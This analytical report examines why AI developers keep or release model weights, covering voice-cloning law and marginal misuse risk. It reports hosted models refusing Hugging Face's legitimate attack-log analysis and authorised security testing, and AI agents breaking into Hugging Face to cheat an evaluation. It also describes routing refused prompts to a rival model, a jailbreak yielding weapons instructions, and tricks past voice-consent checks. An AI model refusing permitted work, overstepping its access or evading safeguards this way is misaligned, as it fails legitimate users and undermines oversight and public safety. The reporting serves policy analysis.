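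4 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

and OpenAI publishes, even with s still at 0. Raising s to 0.9 as well takes the total only to 0.95. This would still be a release cascade, because rivals' releases caused it, but commercial pressure would account for nearly all of the change.

The gain from adoption can also fall. Once people could download F5-TTS and similar models, an open version of VALL-E would have been one free voice-cloning model among several. If A for the laboratory with no product dropped from 2 to 0.5, its total after the rival's release would be

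0.5 − 0 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.9

Microsoft may have kept VALL-E's weights closed because releasing an old research model was no longer worth the trouble, even if it had little fear that a release would cause harm or draw blame.

L probably changes much less for a frontier language model. In 2026, customers were still paying Anthropic for work they could have sent to a cheaper open model, and a company that published its newest model would have risked losing such income.

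### Five explanations compared

The table compares five explanations with the four cases and three decisions that serve as checks. "Fits" means the explanation would lead one to expect what the developer did. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Decision | Income from paid access | Lead over open models | Legal exposure and blame | A service that meets lawful demand | Stated principle |
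|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Claude's weights | Fits | New models only | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| OpenAI keeps its frontier weights | Fits | New models only | Partly | Fits | Does not fit |
| Microsoft withholds VALL-E | Does not fit | Does not fit | Partly | Later years only | Partly |
| OpenAI keeps Voice Engine's weights | Partly | Unknown | Fits | Since December 2025 | Partly |
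| Check: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| Check: Microsoft publishes VibeVoice, then withdraws the 7B model | Does not fit | Does not fit | Withdrawal only | Does not fit | Partly |
| Check: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Fits | Fits | No bearing | No bearing | Does not fit |

Income and a lead over open models are hard to separate as explanations, because a lead is much of what customers pay for. Together they explain the decisions about language models well. OpenAI published a model weaker than the ones it was selling, and Anthropic kept selling Claude but dropped a pledge that might have forced it to stop development. Neither explains why Microsoft kept VALL-E closed, since it never sold the model, or why it published VibeVoice, which was unusually good at long conversations.

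The main difficulty is that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weights of their former flagships, even though those models now earn little. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, says in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that the leading laboratories keep older models closed partly because they fear distillation. If so, L should include sales that a developer might later lose to competitors who learned from its old weights. L is then larger than an old model's own sales would suggest, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

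A company that runs a service already has most of the lawful customers it would gain by publishing its weights, and they pay, so the A in its calculation covers only the people a service can't satisfy. Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models for some of its work because certain data must not leave its systems. The firm also says that commercial services regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. OpenAI wanted to reach similar customers with gpt-oss.

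Restricted voice services leave fewer customers with a reason to demand model weights. A company that wants a voice for its telephone line can apply to OpenAI or Microsoft instead. But this cannot explain why either company first withheld its model, since both did so long before they offered such a service.

Public statements are a poor guide to what these companies did. The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft (2026) posted on its site, argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Microsoft and OpenAI both signed it without opening the models they were withholding, and Anthropic has praised harmless open models without publishing one.

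A principle may have more effect when a company attaches a test to it. OpenAI rated gpt-oss below its High threshold before publishing the weights, and it has not published the weights of any model it rates above that threshold. But it sells access to those stronger models, so it would probably have kept their weights private even without the threshold. The threshold's effect would be easier to judge from a dangerous model that OpenAI did not sell and had some other reason to publish.

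### Legal exposure and blame

A rival's release does little to reduce E, the damage to a developer from being blamed, because blame depends on whose model people use. It can reduce the extra harm from the developer's own release, since people could have used the rival's model instead.

The legal risk of releasing a language model's weights is very uncertain. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent for whether a company would be negligent if it published a frontier open-weight model that later enabled a large attack. New rules have not clearly increased this risk. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the American government had finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models and that, according to a leak, the scheme did not cover open-weight models.

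Lawmakers have given more attention to voices. A US federal ruling on automated calls, a Tennessee law and a bill in Congress all put more legal risk on people who misuse a cloned voice than on the developer of a general voice-cloning model.

#### Automated calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that this covers AI-generated voices, including clones. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), allows companies to make these calls if the recipient has agreed in advance, and there are exceptions, including for emergencies. It is therefore narrower than the announcement in which the FCC said it had made such voices in robocalls illegal. The message must identify who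 is responsible for the call, and a sales message must let the recipient opt out of further calls.

The ruling requires a caller to get consent from the person who answers the phone, but not from the person whose voice the caller has copied. OpenAI and Microsoft ask for consent from the person whose voice is copied in their services.

These duties fall on callers. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated them, according to Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024). The FCC had already imposed a $5,134,000 penalty on the people behind calls meant to discourage voting in 2020. Penalties of that size could deter a political consultant or a telemarketer, but a developer that publishes weights does not call anyone. A company that runs a voice agent and also places its calls is much closer to what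 the ruling covers, so the ruling may concern a service more than a developer of downloadable models.

The FCC's ruling on AI voices also carries less authority than it did in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that federal district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke discusses the AI voice ruling among the FCC orders affected. It expects more disputes over who "makes" or "initiates" a call, which would matter to any developer whose service someone else used to place calls.

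Courts could still reach the FCC's conclusion from the words of the Act. The FCC cited a federal appeals court that in 2023 described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice originated by AI. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that companies still need consent for AI calls.

So far, courts have rejected a different part of the FCC's rules. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* reports that a federal appeals court and, in March 2026, a Maryland district court held that consent to a telemarketing call need not be in writing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in July that another appeals court decision in companies' favour did not affect people's right to sue over artificial-voice calls.

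#### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee went further and made some toolmakers liable. Its *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (the ELVIS Act) took effect on 1 July 2024. It gives every individual a property right in their voice and defines "voice" to include a simulation. Anyone who publishes a person's voice knowing that the person has not authorised it can be sued.

The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool if two conditions hold:

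1. The tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual".
2. The distributor knows that the individual did not authorise this.

Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* calls this a new kind of secondary liability because it applies to people who did not misuse anyone's voice themselves. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to such laws, violating the right can also be a misdemeanour. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf, which gives artists a well-funded ally.

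Lawyers disagree in effect about how far the tool clause reaches. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) considers it squarely aimed at those responsible for AI models or platforms that let users generate audio. But the wording the firm quotes refers only to "an individual's" voice, and the enacted text is narrower. The enacted clause fits a model fine-tuned to sing like one particular star well, but it fits VALL-E badly because VALL-E can copy almost anyone and Microsoft would not know whose voice a user had chosen. A plaintiff could reply that a cloning model always produces some particular person's voice, so a cautious company lawyer might still worry. Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, still listed the clause in May 2026.

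The dates also limit how much the Tennessee law can explain. Microsoft withheld VALL-E in January 2023, more than a year before the law or the FCC's ruling. Any concern about the law did not stop Microsoft from publishing VibeVoice in August 2025, when the law had been in force for over a year.

#### The NO FAKES bill

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a similar right across the United States. Senators first introduced it in 2024 and brought back a revised version on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*.

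As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* made a toolmaker liable if its product met any one of three descriptions:

- The developer designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people.
- It had only limited commercial use apart from producing such replicas.
- The developer, or someone working with it, marketed it for that purpose.

The toolmaker also had to know that the product was of this kind, or deliberately avoid finding out. Makers of other tools would not have been liable merely because users created unauthorised replicas with them. A general voice-cloning model that Microsoft advertised for podcasts would probably have been protected.

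The bill introduced in May also excused a company that removed or disabled access to the material as soon as it practically could after learning of a violation. Such a law could reward a company for withdrawing an open model, as Microsoft did with the larger VibeVoice, even if the withdrawal did little to stop misuse. The Judiciary Committee replaced the entire text when it sent the bill to the Senate on 24 June, so these details describe only the May version.

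The bill has support from record labels, film studios, unions and, according to S&P Global (2026), major technology firms. Music Times' *U.S. Revives 'No Fakes Act' as AI Voice and Face Cloning Expands* (2026) reports that open-source developers and small start-ups fear compliance costs would favour big companies, which already have lawyers and moderators. News reports from autumn 2026 showed no vote by the full Senate. Goldberg's *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent* notes that the current Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to start again.

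#### Blame without a lawsuit

The law is a weak explanation for the voice cases because it came too late for VALL-E and mostly targets people other than the developers. Bad publicity is a better explanation. OpenAI denied that its Sky voice imitated Scarlett Johansson but paused it anyway. Two years later, Music Times still cited the dispute as an example in its report on the NO FAKES bill. OpenAI could switch Sky off, but a company that has published a model's weights can only delete its own copy and apologise, and it may keep being blamed for what people do with their copies.

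Fear of blame also fits the difference between language and voice models quite well. Voice cloning produces a recognisable victim, who may be famous, and a recording that journalists can play. Harm from a language model is often harder to trace to a particular developer. However, fear of blame does not explain why Microsoft left the smaller VibeVoice model online.

### How far the comparison can go

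The four cases come from only three companies. They were chosen because the developers kept their weights closed, so they can't show how often a rival's release changes a decision. Estimating that would require finding every developer that was withholding a model when an open equivalent appeared, then counting how many released the weights. Meta would belong in that sample, since it kept Muse Spark closed at first.

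Developers usually have several reasons at once for keeping weights closed. Anthropic would probably keep its newest weights closed even if one of its reasons disappeared, so the outcome can't show which reason mattered most. The checks help a little by separating some of the causes. For example, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a voice-cloning model, when it could expect some legal risk, which shows that such risk did not always stop it from publishing.

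Most of what is known about motives comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to describe their decisions favourably. They may prefer to talk about safety when they withhold a model for profit, or about democracy when they publish one to win customers. Microsoft's silence about why it withheld VALL-E is no easier to interpret.

A related weakness of the decision rule is that anyone with enough freedom to choose A, L, E and w after the event can make it agree with any decision. The rule is useful only if some of the terms can be estimated independently, as Anthropic's revenue figures allow to some extent for L. It would also count against the rule if a company published its best-selling model as soon as a rival matched it, with no sign that its sales, customers or legal position had changed, but no company in these cases did so.

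### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

If developers keep weights closed to protect sales and avoid blame, a government that wants more open models has to change those incentives, because waiting for another rival to release its weights may achieve little. The Manhattan Institute proposes one way to do this for American language models.

The Institute wants more American open models because Chinese ones have become the default for many developers. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent. Chinese companies also use more generous licences: among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases carried one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American releases. The Institute blames part of the American weakness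 on irregular releases, which leave developers unable to plan around the next model.

It also identifies what the leading laboratories want in return, which is a safe harbour from antitrust law, the law that restricts cooperation between competitors. They have asked Congress for this so that they can work together against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security problems.

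The Institute would let a laboratory claim the antitrust protection only if it committed to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

In the decision rule, the protection adds a benefit B that a developer receives only if it publishes:

A + B − L − E − wH(1 − s) > 0

The seller of access was at −4.4 after a rival's release, so B would have to be worth more than 4.4 to make it publish its flagship. For an older model, L might have fallen from 5 to 2. The total without B is then

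2 − 2 − 1 − 0.4 = −1.4

and protection worth more than 1.4 would be enough. The scheme is therefore much more likely to produce last year's models than this year's.

The independent evaluation is meant to keep H low, however much harm other open models already enable. It might also reduce E, because a company that had passed an outside test could better defend itself against a claim of carelessness. But a government would have to decide who runs the tests, what counts as passing and whether a company that fails still gets the protection.

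The Institute admits that a suitable model must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose its developer's valuable designs. It thinks such models exist but calls the range narrow. In August 2025 gpt-oss met the last two requirements reasonably well. The Institute cites a government evaluation in which gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. A year later it was no longer strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, and a stronger successor might not be safe enough to publish. A laboratory might also keep to its schedule by publishing weak models, unless the agreement carefully defined "capable".

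The plan would do little for voice cloning, where developers seem to worry less about lost sales than about being blamed for misuse. A law that protected the makers of general tools, as the NO FAKES bill did when senators introduced it, might make Microsoft or OpenAI more willing to publish a voice model, but it would not prevent bad publicity if someone misused the model.

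## Does withholding reduce harm when open equivalents exist?

One argument against withholding a model is that it stops no attacker if anyone can download a comparable one. A fraudster who can't get VALL-E can use Qwen3-TTS, and a hacker who loses access to Claude can run Kimi K3. Withholding does slightly hurt other people, mostly those who would have used the model well, such as a patient who has lost her speech or a security team investigating a break-in.

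The objection that withholding does little to reduce harm when open equivalents exist is largely right about voice cloning in recent years. It is less convincing for the newest language models, because people have gone to considerable trouble to misuse Claude even though they could have downloaded an open model.

### Marginal risk and the evidence it needs

The objection is a claim about marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. For a voice-cloning model, an analyst would:

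1. Identify the threat, for example a fraudster who telephones a grandmother in her grandson's voice.
2. Establish how much of this fraud already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as banks' checks on large transfers.
4. Find evidence of how much fraud the open model would add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

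Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. These six studies also don't show that the added risk is small.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. It reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That judgment needs revisiting now that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

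Researchers judged that open models added considerable risk beyond that of existing tools when used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long been able to fake such images in Photoshop, but fine-tuning an open image model on a particular person made the task much easier for someone without skill.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since a service's safeguards may fail. An analyst therefore has to check both how well the closed service keeps attackers out and which open models they could download instead.

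### What the fraud figures can show

Consumer Reports cites Federal Trade Commission figures of more than 850,000 reports of "imposter scams" in 2023, with losses of nearly $2.7 billion. The Commission has since reported losses of $3.5 billion, according to a 2026 complaint about the voice-cloning company Speechify posted on the Consumer Federation of America's website. The complaint also cites FBI figures for 2025, when more than 201,000 older victims reported losing over $7.7 billion, an average of more than $38,000 each.

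These totals cover many kinds of scam, most of which need no cloned voice, and don't show which tool a fraudster used. Investigators would often struggle to find out. A victim may have only a memory of the call, and even if there is a recording, a detection program may fail to identify the voice as synthetic, as AASIST mostly did with Qwen3-TTS. A company that sells voice cloning can search its customer records, but no such records exist when someone runs F5-TTS at home.

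A small calculation shows why the totals can't settle the question. Suppose that cloned voices played a part in 5 per cent of the $7.7 billion, and that publishing one more good model would have increased that part by 1 per cent. Both percentages are invented. The extra loss in a year would be

$7.7 billion × 0.05 × 0.01 = $3.85 million

That would be serious for the victims, but it is only 0.05 per cent of the total, too little to notice in the annual figures. Official statistics therefore can't show whether withholding VALL-E prevented any fraud.

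### What a fraudster could use instead

Tests of the alternatives are more informative. In March 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of six commercial products. According to IT Brew (2025), its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio to see what each company did to confirm that the speaker had agreed.

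| Product | Check before cloning | How a user could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Make a false declaration |
| Resemble AI | The user records audio in real time | Play an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | The user records a consent statement | Fake the statement with another cloning service |

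NBC Miami reports that the investigators fooled Resemble AI this way, and calls Descript's check "somewhat effective". The journalist Thomas Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account.

The study was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied on information from the companies, some of which did not reply. It also showed what fraudsters could do with these services but didn't measure how often they did it. The main finding holds despite these limits, because a tick box can't stop someone who is willing to lie.

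By March 2025, a fraudster with a recording of his target could clone the voice on a website without any technical skill. Publishing VALL-E's weights would have given him a harder way to do the same thing, so Microsoft's decision to keep them private probably prevented very little fraud from then on. It may have prevented more in early 2023, when VALL-E had no clear open equivalent.

Two months after OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported on tests in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that popular voice-cloning tools let users impersonate political leaders. OpenAI had kept Voice Engine from being used this way, but people who wanted to clone a politician's voice could use other tools.

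Consumer Reports' findings also suggest that checks on consent matter more than keeping weights private. Private weights don't prevent misuse if a company lets strangers clone any voice through its website. OpenAI's later consent procedure would have blocked the two simplest tricks in the test. If every commercial service used a similar check, fraudsters would have to install an open model or find someone to run one for them. The extra work might deter some of them.

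### Misuse that Anthropic could see

Anthropic's security researchers studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) described five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

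In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to study changes that could help it spread and evade immunity. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

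The operator regained access within days. The platform also sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse, and the platform's developer later wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic discovered the research and made it less convenient but did not stop it.

Safeguards seem to have achieved more in the second case. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic could see only activity on its own service, so it could not know whether the researcher also used an open model.

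In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through. A customer of an unauthorised reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions, and that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users, which requires keeping the weights private.

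Work begun with a closed model can also continue on an open or locally run one. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban ended his use of Claude for design but did not shut the system down.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its oversight works. It also chose these cases as notable examples, so they don't show how much misuse it failed to detect.

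### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into the company in July 2026. They entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. To find out what the agents had done, the company wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

Its staff first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the real attack commands in the log triggered the providers' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials and the attacker's data stayed inside the company.

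Z.ai released GLM-5.2 exactly a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. If Z.ai had withheld it, Hugging Face would have had to try an older open model, which might have been slower or less accurate.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but weaker evidence on whether Anthropic should publish Claude's. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The obstacle was a safeguard, which Anthropic could relax for security teams it had approved in advance. Even an approved team would still have to send the log to another company, however, so confidentiality would remain a problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised defenders to test hosted models on real malicious material before an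 emergency and to keep an open-weight model ready.

The attackers were closed models. OpenAI said they were looking for information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. Keeping weights private does not prevent this kind of accident, because the developer itself is running the model.

### When an equivalent is not quite equivalent

The objection assumes that the open model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. It probably is for much voice fraud, since a cloned voice only has to convince a worried relative on the telephone. It may not be good enough for hacking. Kimi K3, for example, trailed the best closed models by a wide margin at exploiting browser flaws.

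Another kind of evidence comes from the people Anthropic banned, who used resellers, false identities and foreign servers to reach Claude when they could have downloaded a capable model for free. Presumably they found Claude better or more convenient, so Anthropic could take away something they valued, at least for a while.

That evidence is about Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models in the operations it described. Those models' safeguards may have deterred misuse, although Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

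### What a few months are worth

Open language models usually take three to seven months to catch up with closed ones. A delay of that length reduces harm only if defenders can use the time.

They often can with software. Suppose that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. After a delay of four months, the share still vulnerable is

(1/2)^(4/2) = 25%

If owners secured three-quarters of vulnerable systems within four months, an attacker who got the tool four months late would have a quarter as many targets. That rate is hypothetical. Owners can fix only the flaws that someone has found, so it matters that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't include a count of attacks that the head start prevented.

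A delay of a few months would achieve much less in biology if Amodei is right that defences against a new pathogen take years. Voice cloning is somewhere in between. Banks can stop identifying customers by their voices, as OpenAI urged in 2024, but people can't quickly get better at recognising a fake of a relative's voice.

Distillation can shorten the delay. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's efforts to distill Claude. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The distilled model does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

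### Who can use the tool

A model that is easier to use can add harm even if experts could already do what it enables. The spread of faked sexual images is the clearest precedent. Anthropic reports something similar in hacking, where several individual criminals and an activist with stolen access keys each attacked many victims. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

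Those hackers used Claude, a closed service, so keeping the weights private did not by itself stop them from using the model. But safeguards are easier to remove permanently from an open model. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard took a week to get Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, using a method it called simple. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells protection for AI systems, and the instructions may not be correct.

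Very large open models are still awkward to run. People without the hardware can rent computing power or use a company that hosts the model, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. Small voice models run on ordinary computers, so developers can't monitor them this way. Few people downloaded re-uploaded copies of VibeVoice 7B, which hints that even a little inconvenience deters casual users, though others could get the model elsewhere.

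Ease of use is a good reason not to turn a dangerous capability into a convenient public service, but a weaker reason to withhold the weights of an old research model like VALL-E when more convenient products already do the same job.

### The costs of withholding

Voice cloning is useful to people who have lost their speech. OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine helped one such patient, while VALL-E was not available to any. Withholding a model now deprives these patients of less, because their families can use an open model with an old recording. The families still need someone to install the software, and a hospital may want a supported service.

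Withholding a voice model also hinders research on detecting synthetic voices, because a detector needs examples to learn from. Researchers can generate as many as they like with an open model but not with VALL-E. This matters little while fraudsters can't use VALL-E either. The problem is greater with a commercial service that criminals can use but researchers can study only on the company's terms. A company can reduce this problem by working with people who build detectors. ElevenLabs, for example, formed a partnership with the detection company Reality Defender, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

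Kapoor and colleagues list several kinds of research that need a model's weights, including studies of how it works internally and how its safeguards fail. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. Closed models' filters can also interfere with legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behavior that must include abusive posts. Researchers can often use an open equivalent instead. They have also used open models to find attacks that worked on closed ones, which helps both developers who want to defend against those attacks and people who want to use them.

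An open model can't be used to check a developer's claims about its closed one. Outsiders could not test Microsoft's claim that VALL-E 2 had reached human parity, however good F5-TTS became. Publishing the weights would have allowed that test, although it would not have revealed whether the training data overlapped with the test recordings. Microsoft could also have run VALL-E 2 on the public list of test samples for F5-TTS and released the audio for others to judge, without releasing the model.
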